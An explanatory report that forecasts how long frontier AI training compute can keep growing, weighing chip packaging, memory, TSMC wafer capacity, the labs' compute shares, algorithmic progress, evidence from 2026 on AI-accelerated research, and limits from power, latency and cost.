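Packaging capacity has grown about 1.86x a year since the end of 2024. The computing power of new chips grew 2.5x a year, so each packaged wafer delivered roughly 1.34x as much computing power as the year before. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to a scenario about the near future of AI, divided expected growth similarly, with 1.35x from better chips and 1.65x from more of them. Better chips can also raise the total computing power produced suddenly. Shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

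If demand for computing grows 5x a year and each wafer delivers 1.34x as much computing each year, demand for packaged wafers grows 3.7x a year. Doubling capacity from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers a month would cover just over six months of that growth. TSMC needs at least a year to build that capacity, so packaging cannot support 5x annual growth in chip output.

The doubling in capacity could support growth of about the present 2.5x a year, depending on when the new capacity opens. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) forecasts that capacity will reach 260,000 in 2028, while the optimistic suppliers expect about that much by the end of 2027. The computing power of new chips would be able to grow 2.7x if the doubling took one year, but only 1.9x a year if it took two.

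Equipment could cause delays. Chen (2026) found in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging machines took at least seven to nine months to deliver, and that in July TSMC had still not divided its orders among suppliers. Chip designers could turn to other packaging companies, including Intel, but they would still need memory.

Published forecasts for memory are lower. In 2024 SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow 60 percent a year, and one analyst firm expected output to grow 45 percent a year until 2028. Both forecasts were too low at first. Micron estimated the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, though higher prices may explain part of the increase. If output grew only 45 to 60 percent a year, and each unit of computing needed as much memory as before, chip output would grow 1.5x to 1.6x a year. Designers can avoid some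 of that slowdown by using less memory per unit of computing, though this reduces performance somewhat.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the world's chip production could support by 2030. It assumed that output of AI chips would grow 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with packaging and memory, and that AI would use about a fifth of advanced wafers. It also assumed that one lab would get 10 to 40 percent of these chips and use about 80 percent of its share for training, and that the run would last two to nine months.

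On these assumptions, a lab could train on 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The median is 100 million, or 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest run is 50 times the smallest, but training compute growing 5x a year would cover that gap in only 2.4 years. Growing at that pace from Grok 4 in July 2025, training runs would reach the bottom of the range in autumn 2028, the median in early 2030 and the top in spring 2031.

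Chip production has so far run near the top of Epoch's assumptions, since packaging has almost doubled each year. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5x a year, a tenth of it will reach 100 million in spring 2030. A lab could use a tenth of the stock for one run if it held 30 percent of the world's chips and used a third of them. The median still looks reasonable, although both shares are generous assumptions.

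Epoch also considered an extreme case in which TSMC gave all its capacity at 5nm and below to AI chips until 2030, and so made no phone or computer processors on those processes. That raised the range to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, about ten times as much. At the 4x yearly growth that Epoch assumed, a tenfold gain buys ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.7 years, or 1.4 years at 5x. The top of the range rises only fourfold, which is one year of growth at 4x.

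### Taking wafers from phones and computers

A less extreme version of this shift is likely, because AI used little of the world's advanced logic in 2025. The four designers took more than 90 percent of packaging capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch divided TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer to estimate a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It then estimated the designers' wafer use from their chip sales, die sizes and the share of dies that work. Companies disclose few of these numbers, so the 12 percent is approximate.

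Almost no packaging or memory supply was left to reallocate. Going from 90 percent of the supply to all of it adds a ninth, which covers less than a month of growth at 5x a year.

AI had much more room to expand its share of logic wafers. If that share rose from 12 to 95 percent, AI would get 7.9 times as many wafers, close to the tenfold gain in Epoch's extreme case. With no growth in total wafer output and no improvement in chips, that would buy ln 7.9 / ln 5 = 1.3 years.

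In practice, wafer output grows and chips get better. The table compares the fixed case with one in which advanced wafer output grows 20 percent a year, the top of the range in Epoch's 2024 study, and computing per wafer grows 1.34x a year.

| Growth in the computing power of new AI chips | Wafers and chips stay as they are | Wafers and chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
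| 4x a year | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.5x a year | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |

At the present growth rate of 2.5x, AI would use nearly all advanced logic by early 2030. If wafer output grew only 5 percent a year, the bottom of Epoch's range, that would happen a year sooner.

All of these times assume that packaging and memory grow as fast as AI's use of logic, which is the hardest condition to meet. TSMC packaged about 50,000 wafers a month over the period that Epoch studied. If packages kept the same design, using 7.9 times as much logic would require packaging about 400,000 wafers a month, one and a half times what TSMC plans for 2028.

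AI designers can probably get the wafers by outbidding other customers. Apple bought about 90 percent of TSMC's 3nm output in 2023, so one buyer has dominated a leading process before. But AI data centers also need ordinary processors and networking chips from the same factories, so AI chips can't reach a 95 percent share. Nvidia's Rubin chips will use 3nm, so competition for it will become severe well before AI has taken over the 5nm lines.

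AI's share has probably also risen since 2025. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that high-performance computing, TSMC's category for AI chips and other powerful processors, brought in 68 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphones brought in 21 percent. If TSMC shifted all its smartphone business to high-performance computing, that category's revenue would grow by 31 percent. An equal rise in AI chips would cover two months of 5x annual growth. Revenue is a poor measure of wafers, and the category includes many non-AI chips, but the figures suggest that AI would gain less from taking over phone capacity than its 12 percent share implies.

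### The labs' share of the world's compute

A lab can also grow by taking over chips that other companies already use. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, or 6.1 million in total. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies divide chips among many uses.

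In May 2026 Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold had been in operation at that time, because some were still waiting to be installed. The five labs then had 38 to 51 percent of the working stock, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18 to 24 percent. The rest probably served smaller AI companies, openly available models, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

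In one example, the two leaders start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln(4/3)) and reaches 80 percent after 4.8 years, in autumn 2030.

The world's stock of computing capacity may not keep tripling each year. It grew 2.6x in the year to late 2026, and chip sales are growing 2.5x a year. The table shows how much the result depends on the stock's growth rate, assuming the leaders still grow 4x a year.

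| World's stock grows | Leaders' share reaches 40 percent | Leaders' share reaches 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.6x a year | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 2.5x a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |

At 2.5x, the two companies would reach 80 percent in late 2028, almost two years earlier than in You's example. If all five labs grew 4x a year from a combined share of 38 percent, they would reach 80 percent in summer 2027.

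The labs may fall short of both the growth rate and the final share. Epoch AI puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 3x a year, and higher rental prices could keep its computing power from growing much faster than that. A lab growing 3x a year in a world growing 2.5x needs 3.8 years to double its share. The final share may also be lower than 80 percent. About 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, and Google commits about half of its compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as Gemini's business users. If the two leaders could reach only 60 percent, the 2.9 years in the last row would fall to 2.3.

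Rental deals between labs buy little time. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, enough for two months of growth at 4x a year. The deal raised the leaders' share of world compute but left the five labs' combined share unchanged.

Growth of 5x a year in a lab's largest training run could be the product of 2.5x growth in the world's stock of chips, 1.6x growth in the lab's share of that stock, and 1.25x growth in the share of the lab's chip time that the run uses. When the lab's share of the stock stops rising, the run's growth falls to 3.1x a year. When the run's share of chip time also stops rising, growth falls to 2.5x a year, the same rate as the world's stock.

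By You's estimate, keeping the leaders at 4x would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending on chips and data centers every year.

### Could factories grow faster?

Faster growth in chip production can postpone this slowdown by more than a one-time jump in output. Suppose the two leaders start with 20 percent of the world's chips and grow 4x a year, while the world's stock grows 2.5x a year. Doubling the whole stock overnight would delay the date when they reach 80 percent by 1.5 years. Raising the stock's growth from 2.5x to 3x a year would delay it by 1.9 years.

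The advantage of faster growth takes time to build up. A stock growing 3x a year needs 3.8 years to become twice as large as one that starts at the same size and grows 2.5x. If the leaders grew 5x a year instead of 4x, they would reach 80 percent of the stock in two years. Doubling the stock would then add a year, while growing it 3x a year instead of 2.5x would add only eight and a half months.

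Growth of 3x a year would be high by past standards. Epoch AI found that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. The world's stock of AI computing power grew 3.3x a year from 2022 to 2025, but part of that growth came from reallocating existing production. Memory makers produced two to three times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2024 as in 2023, largely by converting production lines for ordinary memory.

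If each wafer keeps delivering 1.34x more computing a year, the number of packaged wafers must grow 2.2x a year for total computing output to triple annually. TSMC planned to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to 赵 in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*. That is still too slow for output to triple each year. TSMC is building packaging plants in Chiayi, Taiwan, and has a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor that includes two plants in Arizona.

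Logic chip capacity grows much more slowly. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Epoch AI found in a 2024 study that capacity grew 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, while TSMC's investment rose 15 percent a year. Epoch AI estimated that wafer output could grow 27 percent a year if investment rose 50 percent a year.

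The rate of wafer growth will matter most once AI uses nearly all advanced logic. If wafer production then grew 8 percent a year, the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow 1.45x annually, including gains from better chips. With 27 percent wafer growth, it would grow 1.7x. Both rates are well below today's 2.5x, because today's growth comes partly from taking wafers from other customers.

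TSMC is directing most of its new capacity to advanced processes, so its advanced logic capacity could grow faster than its total capacity. According to 张 in *台积电法说会*, it had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026. It plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3nm factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028.

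TSMC also expects to double its yearly output of 2nm chips in 2027. But in the third quarter of 2026, 2nm made up only 8 percent of its wafer revenue, while all chips at 5nm and below made up 69 percent. Doubling 2nm output would therefore add about 12 percent to output at 5nm and below, measured by revenue, and buy less than a month at 5x growth.

Lithography could slow the expansion further. TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to adopt ASML's next generation of EUV machines, so factories opening before then will need more of the current machines. The company told investors in October that equipment was in short supply. Wei said customers kept raising their orders even as TSMC expanded, and that he could not tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow.

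## How much time better algorithms buy

A developer that cannot get enough chips can also try to get more out of the ones it has. Researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for these improvements by multiplying training compute, *C*, by *A*, which measures how much more one FLOP achieves with current methods than with those of a chosen starting year. If *C* grows 5x a year and *A* grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x.

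### How researchers measure better algorithms

The usual method is to pick a score and compare how much compute models needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. They found that by 2019 newer programs could match its score with one forty-fourth of the training compute, an improvement of 1.7x a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds a second method, which compares models trained with about the same compute, within a factor of √2 either way, to see how much more capable the newer ones are. The two methods give the same rate only if a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs.

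The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They analyzed hundreds of models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8x a year, which forecasters usually round to 3x. Ho and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000x.

Their figure covers only pre-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training methods, such as tool use and better prompting, contributed another 3x a year. Together with growth in training compute, the pre-training and post-training gains would make effective compute grow more than 30x a year.

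In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured how quickly the length of tasks that models could complete had grown, estimated how much of that growth came from extra compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. They estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, including post-training. But the 95 percent interval runs from 1.9x to 37x, which is so wide that the result barely helps in choosing between the other estimates.

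### Gains that appear only in large runs

The 22,000x figure is hard to account for by testing improvements individually. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of up to 29 million parameters, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together they reduced it by 7.9x, well short of the 21.7x expected from multiplying their separate savings. Adding published estimates for better data, sparse models and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to 76x.

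Their explanation is that the most important improvements save more compute as runs get larger. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If that trend holds up to the size of a typical large run in 2023, the saving there is 352x. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text gives another 3.7x, and everything else they tested gives 2.6x. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

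The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times that total. Better data could explain part of the gap, but the 2024 figure may also be too high. Whitfill has argued that it includes some gains that came from larger runs rather than better methods, and that correcting this could cut the figure by a factor of about ten. The yearly rates differ less than the totals, since 22,000x over eleven years averages only 2.5x a year.

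The choice of starting point matters more. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of sparse Transformers trained with ever more compute. These models' efficiency improves 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with each larger run. It doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because sparsity saves a constant factor of two. So a high historical rate does not show that today's methods are still improving.

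The 352x figure is extrapolated to training runs far larger than any in the experiments, and a small change in the LSTM's slope would change it considerably. The work also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which by one 2025 estimate were equivalent to using ten times the pre-training compute. It is better evidence of where past gains came from than of the current rate of progress.

For each estimate of a year's improvement in algorithms, the table shows how long training compute growing 5x a year would take to have the same effect.

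| Estimate | Improvement per year | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7x | 4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x | 5.5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8x | 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, including post-training | 3.5x | 9 months |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, including post-training | 9x | 16 months |

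### One large saving or a faster rate

Suppose researchers find a method that cuts the compute needed for any training run tenfold. If a developer's compute stopped growing, the method could replace ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.4 years of growth at 5x a year, assuming other methods kept improving 3x a year as before. If other methods also stopped improving, it would have to make up for growth of 15x a year and would replace ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years of it, or about 10 months.

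The gain from a lasting increase in the rate of improvement compounds. If algorithms began to improve 6x a year instead of 3x, effective compute would be twice as high as on the old trend after one year, four times as high after two, and eight times as high after three. After about 3.3 years the gain would match the tenfold saving, and it would keep growing. The time gained from a single saving grows only with the logarithm of its size, whereas a faster rate reduces how much physical compute has to grow every year. With algorithms improving 6x a year, effective compute could keep growing 15x a year while physical compute grew only 2.5x a year, the current growth rate of chip sales.

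If algorithms improve 3x a year, doubling the speed of progress means improving 9x a year, not 6x, because two years of improvement then fit into one.

### Why savings rarely reduce the need for chips

A developer could repeat last year's model with about a third of the chips, which benefits companies that follow the leaders. The leaders have enlarged their training runs 5x a year since 2020, even as their methods improved.

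A better algorithm makes each chip more productive, which gives developers more reason to buy chips. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Rivals usually learn similar methods soon, so a company that used the savings to cut its budget would fall behind those that trained larger models. If the largest savings appear only in large runs, developers have another reason to train larger models.

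Faster research has a similar effect. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI helps researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them.

GPT-5 is a partial exception, since OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. But the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers roughly tripled in 2025, the year it released GPT-5.

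Developers' use of compute grew 5x a year even though they already had the better algorithms. Forecasts of demand for chips or power should therefore not divide that 5x by the 3x from algorithmic progress, which would understate growth as only 1.7x a year.

### How experiments limit algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to describe how experiments, which need chips, lead to better algorithms:

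d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and *E* is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling *E* doubles the speed. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because some of the extra effort is wasted. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If β were zero, the same amount of compute would bring the same percentage improvement every year, but when β is above zero, each further percentage improvement takes more compute.

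Dividing both sides by *A* gives the rate of improvement in proportion to the present level:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β.

If *A*^β grows faster than *E*^λ, the right side shrinks and progress slows. If it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. Over time the two therefore come to grow at the same rate, so that

ln(growth factor of *A*) = (λ/β) × ln(growth factor of *E*).

If experimental compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68. If a chip shortage then cut the growth of all compute to 2.5x a year, algorithmic improvement would slow to 2.5 to the power 0.68, or 1.9x a year, and effective compute would grow 4.7x a year. A forecaster who assumed algorithms would keep improving 3x a year would expect 7.5x.

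The slowdown would affect algorithms fairly soon. If λ is 1, half of the adjustment happens in about the time experimental compute takes to double, which is nine months at 2.5x a year. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1, *A* would rise by the same amount each year, and a tenfold gain would take about eight years instead of two.

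Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes researchers. It replaces *E* with *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α, where *L* is research labor and α is its weight. The estimates for OpenAI are about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, and its staff has grown 1.6x a year. With those values, a fall in compute growth from 5x to 2.5x would slow algorithmic progress only from 2.2x a year to 1.8x. Hiring would soften the effect, unless the lack of money that slowed chip purchases also slowed hiring.

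The equation is plausible, but past data can't confirm it. Compute, staff and algorithms have all grown steadily, so nobody can tell from the trends which of them caused the progress. Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If the best algorithms show their advantage only in large runs, researchers may overlook them until they have enough compute for such runs. A shortage of compute would then delay both the discovery and use of these algorithms.

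### Could AI improve software without more chips?

The number of human researchers grows slowly. If AI does the research, however, a better algorithm can let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find further improvements. If this feedback is strong enough, software could keep improving faster and faster on the same hardware.

In the version with labor, if experimental compute stays fixed and each doubling of *A* also doubles the research labor AI supplies, progress accelerates when α × λ/β is greater than 1 and slows when it is less. The OpenAI estimates give 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64, so progress would slow. But if a doubling of *A* made AI researchers both twice as numerous and twice as productive, the figure would be 1.27 and progress would accelerate. Each of these numbers is uncertain enough to change whether progress accelerates or slows.

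The simpler equation has experiments as its only input, so it excludes such an acceleration by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model applies only until the feedback begins, so the model is not evidence that the feedback cannot happen.

Those who doubt that software can improve on its own point out that ideas need testing. Cotra (2026), who also expects a large acceleration, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much labor it would take to overcome this. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the speed of progress without faster growth in compute. Labor is only one part of finding algorithms. If it matters as much as experiments, it has to rise by the square of the speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 would require four to nine times as much labor.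 The easy ideas run out after some months of faster progress, so Cotra puts the figure at about ten.

Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Multiplying labor by ten makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and multiplying compute by ten as well makes it ten times as fast. The formula assumes that labor can always replace some compute. If the two are poor substitutes, the gain from adding labor levels off sooner.

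The table shows how much depends on the answer.

| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trends | 5x | 3x | 15x | 10 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | 2.5x | 3x | 7.5x | 14 months |
| Compute slows, and algorithms slow with it | 2.5x | 1.9x | 4.7x | 18 months |
| Compute slows, AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | 2.5x | 9x | 22.5x | 9 months |
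| Compute stops growing, AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | 1x | 9x | 9x | 13 months |

In the last case, software alone would nearly maintain the historical pace, but only if algorithms kept improving 9x a year without any growth in experiments.

### Evidence from 2026

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

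The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models. Unreleased models also affected the estimate, which was about 1.7 before the newest of them were included (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

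If the earlier pace of algorithmic progress was equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 15 a year, doubling that pace for a year adds the equivalent of 20 months of growth in training compute at 5x a year. Raising it to 1.4 times the earlier pace for a year adds only eight months.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But training compute is separate from the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic expanded its experiment compute in line with the help its researchers got from AI, less than half of the acceleration came from AI.

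Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. The study also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of the analysis behind that finding is redacted too. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones.

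Even a true doubling would not show that software can improve without more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about 4x a year at the time, so its human and AI researchers had a fast-growing supply of computing power for experiments.

A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," although AI was automating some parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed its Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and more investment in the organization.

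On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement may be compatible with the October finding, because AI can contribute a great deal to a lab's work without making overall progress faster than before. Google's use of AI may also have changed between the two. The October finding rests on published measurements, so it is the stronger evidence on Google's pace up to that point.

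## Money, construction time and which limit comes first

Better algorithms get more out of each chip, but a training run still needs chips, power and data, and the scarcest of them limits its size. Training runs can keep growing for longer only if the supply of the scarcest one increases, and then only until they reach the next limit. The added time is again ln *k* / ln *g*, where *k* is now the factor by which the smallest limit rises.

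### The smallest limit decides

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. A 5-gigawatt campus could power a run of about that size. A 45-gigawatt network of sites, the top of Epoch's range, could power a run of 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the 4x yearly growth that Epoch assumed, this tenfold increase would allow ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.7 more years of growth if nothing else were scarce. But Epoch's median estimate of the chip limit is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which training runs would reach after ln 4.5 / ln 4 = 1.1 years. The remaining extra power would go unused until chip production caught up.

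| Supply increased | Smallest limit afterward | Time bought at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power, to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁹ (chips) | 1.1 years |
| Chips, to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ (power) | none |
| Both | 2 × 10³⁰ (power) | 1.7 years |

The table leaves out data. By the Chinchilla rule, the indexed web has enough text for a run of only 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than the power limit. Epoch's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore already depends on adding images, video or other data to web text. Without such an addition, more power would not allow a larger run.

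These are also limits for 2030, and supplies will keep growing after that. If the computing power of the available chips grew 2.5x a year from 2030, training runs growing 4x a year would reach the chip limit in 3.2 years, compared with 1.1 years if the supply stayed fixed. The order of the limits can also change. The computing power of the largest site has grown 3.3x a year, while the stock of web text grows about 7 percent a year, which increases the size of the run it can support by only 14 percent a year. At those rates, a text limit that started five times as high as the power limit would become the lower of the two after a year and a half.

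Uncertainty makes the combined limit lower than the separate estimates suggest. If power and chips each have an even chance of allowing a training run of a certain size, and the two are independent, the chance that both will allow it is one in four. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production, because companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest in power as well. A stronger correlation would bring the combined limit closer to the smaller of the two separate estimates.

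### The latency limit

Even unlimited chips, power and data could not make a run arbitrarily large, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. Each batch of text changes the model's parameters, and the next batch has to start from the changed values. Within a batch, the layers also run in order, since each one uses the output of the layer before. More chips can share the work inside a layer, but they have to exchange results before the next layer begins.

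Epoch AI calculated the minimum time each layer of a model takes in a training step, using A100 chips as its example. Each layer performs four matrix multiplications in a row on the forward pass and four more on the backward pass. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among the eight chips in a server takes another 9.2. The eight multiplications, including sharing the results, therefore take at least about 110 microseconds, however small each chip's share of the work.

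Epoch rounded the time per layer up to 120 microseconds and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, GPT-4's rumored batch size. On these assumptions, the largest model that a developer could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. It would read 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens in about 230 million steps of a tenth of a second each, and use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in total. A cluster large enough for this run would also have to pass results between servers. With 300 million H100s, this communication raises the time per layer to 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

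Larger batches let a run take fewer steps, but only up to a point. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. Averaging over more text reduces the noise, so the developer can take fewer, larger steps. Once the estimate is accurate, more text hardly changes it, and the run needs almost as many steps as before. Researchers call the batch size at which this happens the critical batch size. Epoch adopted a conjecture that it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, and arrived at a final range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Runs that reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and kept growing 4x a year would enter that range around 2032 and leave it in 2034.

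Epoch assumed that the number of layers also grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. With a fixed batch size, the time a run takes is then proportional to *N*^(4/3) × *ℓ* / *B*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *ℓ* the delay per layer and *B* the batch size. Training compute is proportional to *N*², so the compute of the largest possible run is proportional to (*B*/*ℓ*)^(3/2). Halving the delay or doubling the batch size therefore raises the limit 2.8x, which delays reaching it by nine months if training compute grows 4x a year.

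Developers could shorten the delay by connecting servers more directly, putting more chips in each server, or building models with fewer layers. Meta saved tens of microseconds in training Llama 3.1 by rewriting the software that chips use to communicate. Batches may also grow more than Epoch expected in 2024. Its later design for a 10-gigawatt run used batches of 1.1 billion tokens, 18 times the rumored figure for GPT-4. If such batches work well, the limit of 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP rises 78-fold, allowing another 3.1 years of growth. Latency is therefore very unlikely to be the first limit.

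### What the largest systems will cost

Money may run out much sooner. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov compared the systems used to train leading models at two-year intervals, starting with GPT-4's in 2022. The leading systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion. From 2022 to 2026, computing power would grow about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Performance per dollar would improve 1.42x a year, and higher spending would account for the rest of the growth.

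Spending on the largest system thus rises about 2.35x a year. On that trend, it reaches $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered "still borderline plausible," and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought would probably not happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, a new system improves on the last only through better performance per dollar, or about 1.4x a year. From 2022 to 2028, computing power would have grown 2,000-fold. Repeating that at 1.4x a year takes

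ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22 years,

so the next 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2050. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49x a year for performance per dollar, it would take 19 years.

Other estimates of spending growth are close to Nesov's. *Measuring the AI Economy* puts growth in US spending on AI compute at over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, or about 2.4x. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports slower growth, with the hardware cost of leading machines doubling each year. Even at that rate, the cost of a leading system would rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $770 billion by 2031, a year later than Nesov calculated. Costs have not fallen behind the forecast so far, since Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon site in New Carlisle cost $35 billion.

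In the replies to *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader pointed out that chip designers' profits make up much of the price. If spending stopped growing, competition could force those profits down, and each dollar would buy more computing. An H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, including networking and buildings. Nesov calculated that eliminating the profits would save at most about $31,000 of that, or 62 percent, if they made up 90 percent of the server's price. At 1.4x a year, this one-time saving equals 2.8 of the 22 years.

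The same reader suggested calculating from chip production instead of budgets. If factories made 1.3x as much chip area each year and each unit of area became 1.2x as fast, computing power would grow 1.56x a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Nesov answered that wafers are getting harder to make, so the price per unit of area will probably not fall. In that case, more production would not help a developer that had run out of money.

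The slowdown would be more gradual for a lab's total computing power than for its newest system, because old chips keep working. Suppose a lab's total computing power has been growing 2.5x a year when its spending on chips levels off, and that performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49x a year. If the lab retires no chips, the total still grows 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third. Josh You of Epoch AI gives this gradual slowdown as one reason not to expect AI progress to hit a wall in 2029.

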